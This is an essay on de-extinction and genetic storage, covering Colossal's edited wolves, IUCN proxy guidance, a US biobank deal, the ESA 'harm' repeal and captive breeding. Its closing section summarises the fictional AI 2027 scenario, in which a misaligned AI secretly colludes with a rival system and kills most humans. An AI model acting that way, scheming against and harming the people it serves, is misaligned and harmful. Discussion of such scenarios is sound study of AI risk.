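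Lamm is right that the two sides mostly agree about the biology. Nobody disputes which genes Colossal edited. But if the name is only a question of taxonomy, the people who classify wild members of the dog family are well placed to answer it. Eleven days after the first announcement, the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concluded that the three animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The group had seen no evidence that the pups differed in their traits from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves, and it pointed out that nobody knows enough about the behaviour and ecology of an extinct animal to judge the likeness.

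Their point about traits was stronger in April 2025, when the pups were a few months old, than it is now. Romulus weighs about a third more than an average grey wolf, which is within the range palaeontologists estimate for dire wolves. But Gedman and colleagues describe dire wolves as about the size of the largest living grey wolves, so weight alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Scanning the adults' skulls and limbs and comparing them with the many available fossils would be a better test. Dire wolves had larger jaw muscles than grey wolves, for example, and a proportionately longer penis bone. Raising unedited clones of the same donors on the same diet would show how much of the size comes from the edits.

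Shapiro hopes to learn something similar from Baer and Ghost, who came from a different wolf's cells, edited in the same genes. If they grow as large as Romulus and Remus, that would suggest the edits work in more than one genetic background. But with only two donors, it would be hard to separate the effect of the edits from ordinary differences between two families of wolves.

### What the IUCN means by a proxy

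The canid specialists were applying guidance that the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, its network of volunteer experts, had issued nine years earlier. IUCN SSC's *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016) starts from the premise that no method will produce a faithful replica of an extinct species. It considers three methods: breeding living relatives for ancestral traits, cloning, and genome editing. It prefers the word "proxy" to "de-extinction", which it describes as misleading.

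Colossal's wolves are surely proxies in the loose sense of animals altered to resemble an extinct one. Under the stricter 2016 principles, a project should aim to create a functional equivalent, able to restore some ecological process that stopped when the original species died out. The project should show in advance that it expects such a benefit, and that no living species could provide it more cheaply or with less risk. There should also be suitable habitat where whatever caused the extinction is gone or under control.

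The dire wolf does badly on all of this. The canid specialists say that the mammoths and giant ground sloths it lived alongside are gone and that the grey wolf now occupies its niche. Colossal largely agrees. In a document meant to show that it follows the principles, it calls the animals "proxy dire wolves", accepts that they will inevitably differ significantly from the original, and says that grey wolves already fill the ecological role. It defends the project for its technology instead. The project tested how to make many genetic edits at once in a large mammal, and the company says the same methods have produced four cloned red wolves, a critically endangered American species.

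That is a reasonable defence of the research, and the guidance does list new techniques for living species among the possible benefits of de-extinction. But it also says that a project without an ecological justification "would seem unjustified". The guidance was written for animals intended for release, and Colossal does not intend to release these, so the company may have chosen the wrong standard for itself. The canid specialists called the editing a significant scientific breakthrough but denied that it contributed to conservation.

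Philip Seddon, who chaired the group that drafted the guidance, told the Science Media Centre that the technology might help existing species but that "for now extinction really is forever".

The argument over the name matters in practice because of what the IUCN drafters called moral hazard. If people believe that a later generation can bring back any species, they may do less to save the ones still alive. The drafters worried that frozen zoos might also make people complacent, and warned against letting a species go extinct in the hope of reviving it later, even if good samples have been kept. They gave no measurements of this effect, and edited wolves could have the opposite effect by getting more people interested in extinction. Colossal, which now also has a biobanking agreement with the US government, replies that its money comes from technology investors who would not otherwise have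 funded conservation, and that the effort needed to bring a species back shows how much easier it is to protect one.

### Substitutes that do the job

The company has a better answer for species whose ecological role is still unfilled. Shapiro (2016) made the argument eight years before joining Colossal. She accepted that an identical copy of an extinct species may never be possible, but thought a substitute could still restore lost relationships between species and benefit ecosystems. For example, a tree whose seeds must be swallowed by a large animal does not need that animal to belong to the original species.

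There is good evidence that a substitute species can fill an extinct one's ecological role. On Île aux Aigrettes, a small island off Mauritius, conservationists released giant tortoises from Aldabra, in the Seychelles, to replace an extinct local species. The tortoises eat the fruit of a native ebony tree and spread its seeds. They needed no gene editing, though, and under the 2016 guidance, planners should look for a living substitute like this before they try to engineer one.

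Colossal's planned revivals include the woolly mammoth, the dodo, the moa, the thylacine (a marsupial predator from Tasmania) and the bluebuck (an African antelope). All of them left ecological roles that a substitute might fill, and each revival will need its own justification.

### The mammoth slips to the 2030s

Colossal was founded in 2021 with the mammoth as its main project. It planned to edit elephant cells, start a pregnancy in 2027 and produce a calf in 2028. In August 2026 Lamm told Kluger that he now expected the birth in the early 2030s. He would not give a firm date, but said "Not 2036, but not 2030 either."

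The main reason Kluger gives is that the genetics turned out to be harder than expected. Colossal first estimated that it would need to edit about 60 genes. It now estimates about 150, more than ten times as many as in the wolves, and the number is still rising as the company identifies more of the genes behind each trait. Mammoths had short tails and ears about a tenth the size of an elephant's, both of which saved heat. Their long hair needed oil from glands in the skin to keep it from breaking. Biologists had thought that elephants lacked these glands until Colossal's researchers found small, rudimentary ones. That gives the researchers something to edit, but they still have to find the genes that control the glands.

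The researchers can test some of this without an elephant. They have put pieces of mammoth regulatory DNA, which turns genes up or down, into elephant skin cells and watched the genes respond. In March 2025 the company showed 38 mice edited to have long, shaggy hair. The mice have since passed the trait on to their young. The company also promises a woolly pig. Mice are a cheap way to test whether an edit changes hair, but they reveal little about how 150 edited genes will work together in an animal that weighs several tonnes.

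Relying on elephants will also slow the work. The mammoth's closest living relative, the Asian elephant, is endangered, so Colossal cannot collect eggs or use surrogates on anything like the scale it could with dogs. The IUCN guidance warns about using threatened species for these purposes. An elephant pregnancy lasts about 22 months, so a calf born in 2032 would have to be in the womb by 2030. Females usually have their first calf in their teens, which puts a second generation in the mid-2040s at the earliest.

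Supporters of the mammoth plan hope that herds of cold-tolerant elephants would trample snow and knock down shrubs in the Arctic, which could bring back grassland and help keep the ground frozen. This would take many generations of elephants, in herds spread over an enormous area, and people would have to want them there. Reindeer, musk oxen, bison and horses can already live in the far north and breed much faster than elephants, so under the 2016 guidance Colossal would have to show that its animals could do the job better.

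## Genetic storage in United States endangered-species policy

Colossal also collects cells from living species. In June 2026 it agreed with the US government to store and sequence samples from threatened animals and plants. Less than three weeks later, the government published its repeal of a definition that had restricted damage to such animals' habitat. Conservationists have long worried that people who believe a species is safe in a freezer will be more willing to give up its habitat. The timing doesn't show that one decision led to the other, but the American case is a good place to look for this effect.

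### What Colossal will collect

On 25 June, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding between Colossal and the department's Fish and Wildlife Service. Colossal wants biobanking to cover every species protected by the Endangered Species Act, the 1973 law that restricts what people may do to listed animals and plants. Phelan (2026), in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*, counted 1,662 domestic and 638 foreign species, 2,300 in total. The department, however, said only that it would look for opportunities to expand biobanking and identify priority species, and it set no target. It named Colossal as its partner, although the company is working through its nonprofit arm, the Colossal Foundation.

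The archive will hold living cells, reproductive tissue and DNA, according to Cyprus Mail's *US to create genomic and cellular biovault for endangered species* (2026). Colossal Biosciences also plans to turn some samples into pluripotent stem cells, the starting point for making eggs and sperm in a laboratory. Zimmer and Einhorn (2026) reported in the New York Times that federal biologists will usually collect the samples, with help from company teams where needed. The material will go to Colossal's headquarters in Dallas, and the company intends to keep copies at its other sites later.

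Sampling has begun, but Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Based Colossal and U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Launch BioVault Initiative* describes full coverage as a long-term goal. Covering 2,300 species within the memorandum's five-year term would mean sampling 460 a year, more than eleven times as many as the Frozen Zoo has been adding. Some plants will be easy to sample because a collector can gather their seed. Gabriela Mastromonaco of the Toronto Zoo told Zimmer and Einhorn that sampling the animals means tracking, trapping and immobilising a great many of them.

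The Fish and Wildlife Service had already worked with Revive & Restore to start a biobank for listed species. According to The Wildlife Society, the first 24 species chosen included the Mexican wolf, the Florida bonneted bat and the Sonoran pronghorn.

### Who pays, and who may use the samples

Colossal will pay for analysis and storage, and Lamm put the investment at tens of millions of dollars. The memorandum commits no federal money, but federal biologists will do much of the collecting, so taxpayers will presumably pay for part of the field work.

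Colossal has promised to put the genome sequences online, free for anyone to use. It may use the physical samples for its own research, including "biotechnology development", and when Phelan wrote about the agreement, the company had not explained whether or how it would try to make money from them. Either side can end the agreement, in which case Colossal keeps whatever it collected with its own funding, equipment or staff. That wording could cause arguments over who owns a sample, since a federal biologist might well collect one with a kit that Colossal had paid for.

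Lamm likes to compare the project to the Svalbard seed vault, but in Svalbard the depositors own the seeds and Norway is not allowed to open the boxes. Colossal will both store the samples and use them. Oliver Ryder, a geneticist who works with the Frozen Zoo, thought it risky for the government to leave such material with a for-profit company that has a short track record. Lamm answered that a company with enough capital is more likely to preserve the samples for a long time.

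Colossal has capital, and investors value it at more than $10 billion. But the company is five years old and its revenue comes from cloning pets and horses, while frozen cells need liquid nitrogen for as long as anyone wants to keep them. Copies in several Colossal vaults would protect the samples from a fire in Dallas but not from the company's bankruptcy or a change of strategy. A duplicate set at an independent institution would protect them from those risks too. Mastromonaco, who is working on Canada's own biobanking plan, also asked how Indigenous communities would share in decisions and who would set the rules for outside researchers.

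### Ten vaults and money from the Emirates

The American samples would join a larger network of ten vaults that Colossal plans to build around the world. In February 2026 the company announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates to build a vault in Dubai for cells and tissue from more than 10,000 species. GamesBeat's *Colossal Biosciences partners with U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to launch BioVault* names the Dubai Future Foundation as the partner there.

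Phelan describes the vaults as part of a nine-figure initiative (at least $100 million). The Emirates also invested at least $60 million in Colossal for a share of the company. Colossal works on reviving mammoths and dodos as well as on frozen storage, so the investment should not all be counted as funding for storage.

### Burgum's remarks on de-extinction

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had praised Colossal more than a year before the agreement. When the company presented its dire wolves in April 2025, he wrote on X that de-extinction technology could help "forge a future where populations are never at risk", and that people should celebrate removals from the endangered list, not additions to it. Within two days of the announcement, he also said, "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal", according to an article carried by Nspirement and written by researchers who study attitudes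 to de-extinction. The researchers interpret the remark as an attempt to use de-extinction to justify weaker environmental laws.

Colossal could not have met such a request, because it had only three young edited wolves, none of which could start a population. Even so, the official responsible for most American endangered species was presenting revival as an answer to extinction, as critics of de-extinction had predicted someone in his position would.

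### Habitat and the meaning of "harm"

The Endangered Species Act forbids people to "take" a listed animal, which includes hunting, shooting, trapping, killing or harming it. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service began to interpret "harm" to include habitat damage. From 1981 its definition covered significant habitat change only if the change actually killed or injured animals by seriously impairing behaviour such as breeding, feeding or sheltering. Under that definition, a landowner who felled the forest around a nest of spotted owls could break the law if the owls starved, even if the landowner did not intend to harm them.

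The Service and its marine counterpart proposed to drop the definition of "harm" on 17 April 2025, ten days after Colossal presented its wolves. They received about 358,000 comments. They published the final rule, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026), on 14 July 2026, without a replacement definition. It took effect on 14 September. That day, the Service's director, Brian Nesvik, told staff in a memo that an act without direct intent to harm an animal is not a take, however serious the injury.

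Some habitat protection remains. Federal agencies must still ensure that whatever they fund, authorise or carry out is unlikely to jeopardise a listed species or destroy its designated critical habitat. The owls' landowner would still face restrictions if the logging needed a federal permit that triggered this duty. The government can also buy land for conservation. But the "harm" definition was the Act's main restraint on habitat damage on private land where no federal agency is involved.

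The government defends the change on legal grounds. Nine of the ten verbs describe things people do to particular animals on purpose, and the agencies argue that the tenth should be read the same way. They add that Congress dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, through the duties it gave federal agencies and the power to buy land. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument in dissent in 1995, when the Supreme Court upheld the definition as a reasonable reading. The majority followed *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law.

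In 2024 the Court abandoned that doctrine but said its earlier decisions under it still counted as precedent. The new lawsuits partly depend on what the 1995 decision settled. The agencies say the Court held only that the old definition was permissible, so they were free to repeal it. The conservation groups that sued on the day of publication say the Act's text forbids harming species by destroying their habitat. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) names manatees, grizzly bears, salmon and Hawaiian monk seals among the animals at risk.

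A coalition of 21 attorneys general has also sued. Fortozo (2026), in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, reported that on 7 October the Justice Department asked courts in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases quickly and without a trial. In mid-October the rule was in force and the requests were pending.

### Whether storage had anything to do with it

The government's stated reasons for the rule do not include biobanks or de-extinction. In NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026), Burgum cited common sense, private property, certainty for landowners and the text of the statute. The Department of the Interior (2026) also stressed the burden on landowners and communities, and farm groups had complained for years that the definition interfered with grazing and repairs. The dispute over the definition reached the Supreme Court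 26 years before Colossal existed, and the agencies had almost certainly started drafting the proposal before anyone outside the company had seen one of its wolf pups.

The administration would therefore probably have repealed the definition without Colossal. It is less clear whether the prospect of revival made the repeal easier to defend in public, though Burgum's remarks suggest he thought it might help with that kind of argument.

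Over a longer period, genetic storage and habitat protection developed together. Kurt Benirschke started the Frozen Zoo in 1975, the same year the Fish and Wildlife Service first included habitat damage in its definition of harm. Over the next fifty years, the frozen collections grew and the definition survived, with some narrowing. Zoos and seed banks worked with the Service for much of that time. This is some evidence that a government can store a species' genetic material and still protect its habitat. It isn't a strong test, though, because until recently few people had heard of the collections and nobody was telling the public that extinction could be reversed.

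### What revived species would cost living ones

Reviving extinct species could harm living ones by diverting money from their conservation. Joseph Bennett, an ecologist at Carleton University in Canada, and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in 2017. They studied New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales, where governments have detailed plans for saving hundreds of threatened species. The team picked 11 extinct species from New Zealand and five from New South Wales, matched each with a similar living species that had a plan, and used that plan to estimate what the extinct one would cost to look after. For example, they used the plan for the Chatham Island warbler to estimate that the Chatham bellbird would cost $360,000 in its first year.

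Nobody knew what it would cost to create the animals, so the model leaves that out. It covers only returning them to the wild and maintaining them there. The headline results in University of Queensland's *Resurrecting extinct species might come at terrible cost* (2017) come from two different funding arrangements:

| Place | Who pays | Extinct species conserved | Living species that lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
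| New Zealand | Government, from its existing conservation budget | 11 | 31 |
| New South Wales | Outside donors | 5 | 42 |

The two rows show different kinds of loss. In New Zealand, the government would have to stop work on 31 species, leaving 20 fewer species under care than before. In New South Wales, existing programmes would continue, and the 42 are species that donors could have helped instead. Science News' *De-extinction probably isn't worth it* notes that private funding does less damage than diverting government funds, which the larger figure for New South Wales can obscure.

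The model also counted benefits to other species, since clearing rats to protect one ground-nesting bird helps others nearby. When the government paid, only one extinct animal, a small bird called the Forbes' snipe, showed a clear net benefit to other species. Returning it to the Chatham Islands would require work that many threatened species there also need, though Bennett warned that better cost estimates could eliminate the gain.

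Supporters of de-extinction objected to the study's assumptions. In an article reproduced in Carleton University's *Dr. Bennett in the New York Times* (2017), Ben Novak of Revive & Restore said that de-extinction and conservation do not compete for a fixed sum, because all of his organisation's funding for biotechnology came from private donors or grants outside conservation. Stewart Brand, the organisation's co-founder, said that nobody would seriously consider reviving the species in the study. He preferred the passenger pigeon, whose huge flocks broke branches and fertilised the ground, which helped forests regenerate. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, doubted that enough habitat was left even for the pigeon.

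Brand's objection to the choice of species is fair, because Bennett's team chose animals whose costs they could estimate rather than the best candidates. But a better candidate would still need land, staff and years of monitoring, and the model omits the cost of creating the animals, which could be the largest expense. Novak's point about separate funding applies more to research than to the work that follows, since technology investors may pay for the first birth but are less likely to pay for decades of rat control.

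Freezing cells is much cheaper than reviving species. If Colossal spent $50 million on 2,300 species, it would spend about $22,000 on each, roughly a seventeenth of the bellbird's first-year cost. Bennett's figures are therefore a reason for caution about large-scale revival, but they have little bearing on biobanks, which could take up only a small share of most conservation budgets.

### Whether the promise changes people's minds

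Storage could do more damage by changing attitudes. The IUCN's drafters had called this worry moral hazard, and many specialists share it. Valdez, Kuzma and colleagues (2019) surveyed experts from several disciplines. On the whole, the experts thought de-extinction was more likely to bring hazards than benefits, and moral hazard was among their reasons. They could be wrong about how the public will react.

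In *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, Lean, Latham and colleagues (2025) tested whether the promise of de-extinction makes people more willing to accept an extinction, as critics had predicted. They presented members of the public with scenarios in which some action was likely to cause an extinction and somebody promised to use de-extinction to make up for it. They found no such effect.

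They did find that people who thought de-extinction could bring species back were more likely to accept extinction. Confidence in the technology may make extinction seem less serious, in which case the hazard could grow as the technology improves or as companies persuade more people that it already works. The causation could also run the other way, if people who care little about a species find it convenient to believe that someone can replace it. The association alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers concluded that scientists and companies should be careful how they talk about de-extinction.

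The experiment has other limits as evidence about biobanks. It tested the promise of revival, which is more definite than the promise of a biobank. Its participants were members of the public, who seldom decide what happens to a particular wetland. Officials and developers under pressure to approve a project have more reason to accept a convenient argument, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

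Opinion polls suggest that most people do not regard preventing extinctions and reviving extinct animals as interchangeable. In a 2022 YouGov poll of Americans, 74% supported scientists' efforts to prevent extinctions, while 32% supported bringing extinct animals back and 45% opposed it. Support can be much higher for a familiar animal. In a 2023 survey by Australia's national broadcaster, cited by Turner and colleagues, nearly 70% backed reviving and reintroducing the thylacine. Neither poll included a question on whether people would protect species less if they expected more revivals.

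### The case that storage adds to protection

Colossal's executives say they mean to add to habitat protection, not replace it. Nesvik has also described biobanking as a complement to existing conservation tools. The cloned ferrets support them on the biology, because Willa's cells helped a breeding programme that was already running, and the people running it kept working on habitat and disease.

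Turner and colleagues argue that revival also attracts people who would not otherwise take an interest in conservation. They point out that the IUCN guidance that warns of moral hazard also expects some benefits, because a successful return could give people a strong reason to preserve or restore habitat. For instance, a government that wanted thylacines in Tasmania would have to keep habitat for them. This is plausible for animals that people plan to release, but a vial stored in Dallas gives nobody a reason to keep a forest unless somebody plans to use the vial.

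The argument about new money is better supported. Phelan puts donations to the Colossal Foundation at $100 million since late 2024. Some of the foundation's projects concern living animals. In August 2026 it and the conservation group Re:wild expanded a fund for returning species to the wild to cover seven more species, according to Colossal Biosciences' *Colossal Foundation and Re:wild Expand Flagship Species Reintroduction Fund* (2026). A month later the foundation launched a $4 million partnership with the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, described in Colossal Biosciences' *IUCN Species Survival Commission and Colossal Foundation Launch $4 Million Partnership* (2026). The commission's canid specialists had rejected the company's claims about dire wolves in 2025.

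Finding out how much of this is additional would require a study of the donors. If mammoth de-extinction drew them to conservation, Novak is right and living species have gained. If they would otherwise have given to a wildlife charity, part of the gain is money moved from that charity. The federal budget is stretched in either case. According to Phelan, the endangered list has grown so much faster than funding since 1985 that resources per species have fallen by roughly half.

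The repeal of the "harm" definition makes that shortage more serious. Under the agencies' reading of the Act, buying land is one of the main remaining ways to protect habitat on private property, and it costs far more than storing frozen samples. The agreement with Colossal provides no federal money for land or storage.

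## Species that survive only in captivity

When a species loses its habitat, people can keep it alive in zoos or botanic gardens instead of only freezing samples. The Red List classes a species that survives only this way as extinct in the wild. *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) searched for every species that had depended entirely on human care at some point since 1950 and found 95.

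### Ninety-five species since 1950

| Status in 2022 | Animals | Plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still extinct in the wild | 33 | 39 | 72 |
| Extinct | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Living in the wild again | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The number of species returned to the wild almost equals the number that went extinct, but three-quarters of the species had neither returned nor gone extinct. The losses include three species that reached captivity too late to breed. Lonesome George, a giant tortoise from the Galápagos island of Pinta, spent 40 years as the only known member of his species. On Christmas Island, conservationists caught three whiptail-skinks, all female. The po'ouli is on the list because the last known bird spent its final 78 days in captivity.

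The IUCN has since changed the Red List status of two species. It moved the scimitar-horned oryx from extinct in the wild to endangered in December 2023, and declared Parreys' thermal snail extinct in July 2026. The snail lived in a single warm lake in Romania, which dried up almost completely in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater. Attempts to breed it failed, and the last captive snail died in 2016, according to Artensterben's *2026* (2026). Counting these two changes, at least 13 species have returned to the wild and 12 have died out.

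The milu, or Père David's deer, counted as extinct in the wild in 2022 although more than 9,000 lived across its native range in China, some of them nearly wild. Most of the other animals in this category are far worse off. Half of the 30 animal species with population figures had fewer than 500 individuals. Smith and colleagues estimate that a captive population usually needs at least 1,900 animals to keep its genetic variety, because only about a quarter of them effectively contribute to the next generation. Four-fifths of the species had fewer than 1,900.

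Many of these populations also started small. Conservation geneticists recommend 30 to 50 founders, but eight of the 13 animal species with records began with fewer than 30 captured animals. At least six of the plant species descend from a single plant. Most of the animals live in four or fewer institutions. Six of the plants are each recorded in only one, where a fire or a bankruptcy could make them extinct.

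Seed banking is a cheap way to protect plants that are extinct in the wild, but it is little used. A model predicted that the seeds of 31 of 35 species could survive drying, yet dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of the 39 plants that were extinct in the wild. The rest depended mainly on gardeners to keep growing them.

### Przewalski's horse and the oryxes

People took 53 Przewalski's horses into captivity, but today's population descends from only 12 of them. Zoos had been breeding the species for more than half a century by 1969, the year of the last wild sighting. Conservationists began returning horses to Mongolia in the 1990s. The IUCN listed the species as extinct in the wild in 1996, critically endangered in 2008 and endangered in 2011.

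The horses came back with less genetic variety than their founders had, and most of the loss happened in zoos. Twelve unrelated founders with equal shares would carry about 96% of the wild population's gene diversity, but the managed North American herd retained only about 78% in 2020. Capture therefore removed about four percentage points, and more than seventeen were lost over generations in captivity, because herds were small and some animals bred far more than others. The two cloned foals may restore a little of the lost variety. Frozen cells lose no variety in storage, which is their main advantage over a captive herd.

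The scimitar-horned oryx, an antelope from the southern edge of the Sahara, had a better start. Between 48 and 60 animals founded its captive population, enough to carry about 99% of the original gene diversity, and their descendants multiplied in zoos and on private ranches. The wild herds had disappeared, in large part because of hunting. In 2016 conservationists began releasing captive-bred oryx into a very large reserve in Chad, where they bred, and seven years later the IUCN recognised a wild population again.

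Its relative the Arabian oryx has recovered further. The species was last reported in the wild in 1972, and reintroduction began ten years later from a captive population with 17 wild-caught founders. More than 1,200 mature animals now live in the wild (Nitnaware, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, 2026). On 3 December the IUCN moved the species to near threatened, one step from its safest category (Hooray News, *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status*, 2026).

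All three are hoofed grazers that breed readily in captivity. Their steppe and desert habitats still existed, and governments could protect the released animals from hunters. Few of the species still in captivity both breed readily there and have a safe habitat to return to.

### Tree snails and the Hawaiian crow

A predatory snail introduced by people was wiping out the *Partula* tree snails of the Society Islands, in French Polynesia, so biologists collected what they could and bred them in zoos and laboratories. Five of the species died out in captivity between 1991 and 2015. One of them, *Partula clarkei*, declined abruptly before its last member died in 1996. Researchers blamed a parasite, though others have since questioned that diagnosis.

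The zoos did better with other species and have returned ten of them to the islands. But the released snails face another introduced predator, the New Guinea flatworm. Conservationists are changing their release methods and adding more snails to the released populations.

The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, shows what can happen to an animal that depends more on learning. Its captive population descends from nine birds, so inbreeding is hard to avoid. Starting in 2016, conservationists released 30 young crows on the island of Hawaii after training them to fear the Hawaiian hawk. Hawks still killed many of them, and in 2020 the team brought the last five back into captivity. In 2024 it released five more birds on Maui, which has no resident population of these hawks.

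Lost behaviour does not always end a project. Conservationists began releasing California condors in 1992, recaptured all of them in 1994 because of behavioural problems, and started again the next year. The condor now counts as a wild species again but is still critically endangered.

The original threat can be harder to overcome than inbreeding or lost behaviour. The Guam rail had disappeared from Guam by 1987, largely because of brown tree snakes. A release there, in an area where snakes were controlled, failed after a typhoon destroyed the snake barrier in 2002. The Red List no longer classes the rail as extinct in the wild, but only because birds released on Cocos, a small island nearby, formed a self-sustaining population. Guam is still unsafe for the Guam kingfisher, which the snakes also helped to eliminate.

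Some captive populations fail because nobody is monitoring the whole population. The Catarina pupfish, a small Mexican fish, lost its only spring to groundwater pumping in 1994. Several keepers held the survivors, which were delicate and prone to infection. When numbers fell sharply in 2013, the keepers were probably too scattered to see how serious the decline was, and the last fish died the following year. Zoos with formal breeding programmes can also struggle to coordinate. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of North American programmes in which zoos carried out 57% of recommended transfers and only 20% of recommended pairings.

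### What a colony costs

Keeping enough animals to prevent inbreeding is expensive, and frozen sperm could reduce the number needed. Howell, Frankham and colleagues modelled this for the Oregon spotted frog, a threatened species of western North America, in *Integrating biobanking minimises inbreeding and produces significant cost benefits* (2021). They aimed for a colony that would keep 90% of the wild population's gene diversity for 100 years, or 33 frog generations.

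In a closed colony, the loss builds up. Each generation keeps 1 − 1/(2Nₑ) of the diversity it inherited, where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that contribute equally to the next generation. After 33 generations, the colony retains:

(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))³³

To keep this at 90%, the effective population size (Nₑ) has to be 157. In the wild, these frogs' Nₑ is 8.6% of their actual number, so by the model's estimate, reaching 157 takes 1,826 live frogs.

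Frozen sperm changes the calculation because every tadpole gets half its genes directly from a founder. Inbreeding then levels off instead of building up. After *t* generations it is:

(1 − (½)ᵗ)/(2Nₑ)

Nₑ here is the effective number of founder males in the freezer. With five, inbreeding in the model never rises above 10%. At the same 8.6% ratio of effective to actual males, five effective males correspond to 58 actual males, which the model pairs with 58 live females.

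Howell, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial Costs of Integrating Biobanking*, applied the method to koalas with the same target.

| Species | Closed colony, cost over 100 years | Colony with frozen sperm, cost over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon spotted frog | 1,826 frogs, C$537 million | 58 females, C$21 million |
| Koala | 223 koalas, A$73 million | 17 koalas, A$10.6 million |

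The totals for the two species are not comparable, because the frog figures include a century of inflation while the koala model discounts future spending by 4% a year. The frogs' second-year costs give a better sense of scale. That year, the closed colony costs C$1.75 million and the small one costs about C$65,000, before the cost of using the sperm.

The savings are partly theoretical. No zoo is likely to keep 1,826 spotted frogs, and Howell and colleagues accept that a real programme would probably keep a smaller colony and tolerate more inbreeding. For most zoos, frozen sperm would therefore improve the animals' health more than it would cut costs. The koala model also assumes that every attempt at conception succeeds, but nobody has a reliable way to freeze koala sperm. All 34 koala young listed in the study as born through artificial insemination came from fresh or chilled sperm.

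Storing sperm alone is cheaper still. Equipping one Australian zoo or wildlife hospital to collect and freeze koala sperm would cost about A$187,000, then A$47,000 a year in labour. An average Australian captive programme costs A$200,000 a year, and some programmes for famous species cost up to A$1.2 million. But frozen sperm cannot produce a koala without a living female, so storage is useful only if somebody also pays to keep females alive, in captivity or in the wild.

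Few programmes have tried the combination. When the frog model was published, no amphibian biobank had produced a measurable result in the wild. The main exception among mammals was the black-footed ferret. Research on using frozen ferret sperm cost about US$4.2 million. The sperm added little to the ferrets' overall gene diversity, but the captive programme later released thousands of animals.

Space is limited as well as money. Howell and colleagues cite estimates that more than 900 amphibian species need captive insurance colonies, while the world's facilities can sustain no more than about 50. Zoos also keep animals for education and for visitors to enjoy. In British and Irish zoos, 58% of the animals belong to species that are not threatened, and about 1.5% belong to species extinct in the wild, going by the counts in *Taking stock* (2026). In August, Re:wild and the Bezos Earth Fund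 committed $200 million to 100 species that are critically endangered or extinct in the wild, according to Mongabay's *100 species on the brink get a $200m conservation lifeline* (2026). That averages $2 million per species, enough to run an average Australian captive programme for more than ten years.

Because of this shortage, some specialists now recommend keeping some species only in frozen storage, with no living colony. *The Sixth Mass Extinction and Amphibian Species Sustainability* (2024) argues that amphibians not expected to survive in the wild should either live in captive colonies backed by frozen sperm or be "perpetuated solely in biobanks". This is a reasonable way to save something from hundreds of species that zoos have no room for, but there is currently no proven way to restore a frog species from frozen sperm and skin cells alone.

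### Comparing captivity with the freezer

By 2022, 13% of the species that had depended entirely on human care were living in the wild again, including 19% of the animals and 5% of the plants. No animal species that survived only as frozen material has been restored as a living population, in the wild or in captivity. The closest attempt was with a subspecies, the Pyrenean ibex, whose only clone died minutes after birth.

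Storage has worked better for plants, and one of the two plants in the "wild again" row should count partly as a success for frozen storage. The jaramago de Alborán, a mustard relative from a small Spanish island, was last seen in the wild in 1974, and the IUCN listed it as extinct in 1998. But a Spanish seed bank had kept its seeds, which botanists used to begin a reintroduction in 1999. The island now has a self-sustaining population.

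The comparison is unfair to frozen storage, because most captive species got that far only because people could catch, feed and breed them. The Red List now classes 49,505 species as threatened, and many of them would not survive long in a zoo. The northern white rhino did live in zoos, but it bred too rarely to maintain its numbers. A biobank can accept a skin sample from an animal nobody knows how to breed, but such an animal will usually be hard to revive too.

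Captivity also has an advantage in timing, because captive founders were alive and, in the successful cases, could breed without any new technology. European bison were already breeding in captivity in the 1920s, about seventy years before Dolly the sheep was born.

Captivity can also become indefinite storage. No one had tried to reintroduce 41 of the species that were still extinct in the wild in 2022. Collectors shipped 17 Socorro doves from their Mexican island to California in 1925, and the wild birds disappeared some decades later. By 2022 their descendants had spent nearly a century in cages, or about 37 generations, and none had been released. Each generation can make the birds better adapted to captivity and less suited to the island, a change that does not occur in frozen cells.

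A fairer test is to compare captive animals with frozen cells from the same species, because their breeding biology is the same. This is possible for black-footed ferrets and Przewalski's horses. Captive animals of both species produced enough young to restock the wild, while no clone's descendants have yet been released.

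## Stored humans in accounts of AI takeover

Zoos and freezers both have counterparts in writing about AI takeover, an event in which misaligned AI systems gain effective control of the world against human wishes. Some writers think people might live on in shelters. Others imagine humanity surviving only as data, in the form of genomes and brain scans. These hypothetical scans would be detailed enough to run a simulation of the person, called an upload. Nobody can yet make an upload from a human brain.

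### The memory bank in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company whose AI systems become better than people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. In one ending, called "slowdown", people stay in control. In the other, called "race", a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned.

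Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gain knowledge and influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It builds a successor to serve its aims. The successor makes a secret deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People live in luxury for a while as robot factories spread over the land and much of the ocean. In 2030 Consensus-1 spends about three months building around the remaining human areas. Then it decides people are too much of an obstacle, kills almost everyone with engineered diseases, and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival".

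In *AI 2027*, a memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants by 2035, including humans, with brain scans where appropriate. Nothing else survives from the earlier era. The AI has also engineered human-like creatures that sit in office-like rooms all day, look at readouts of its work and approve of everything. *AI 2027* compares these creatures to corgis and humans to wolves.

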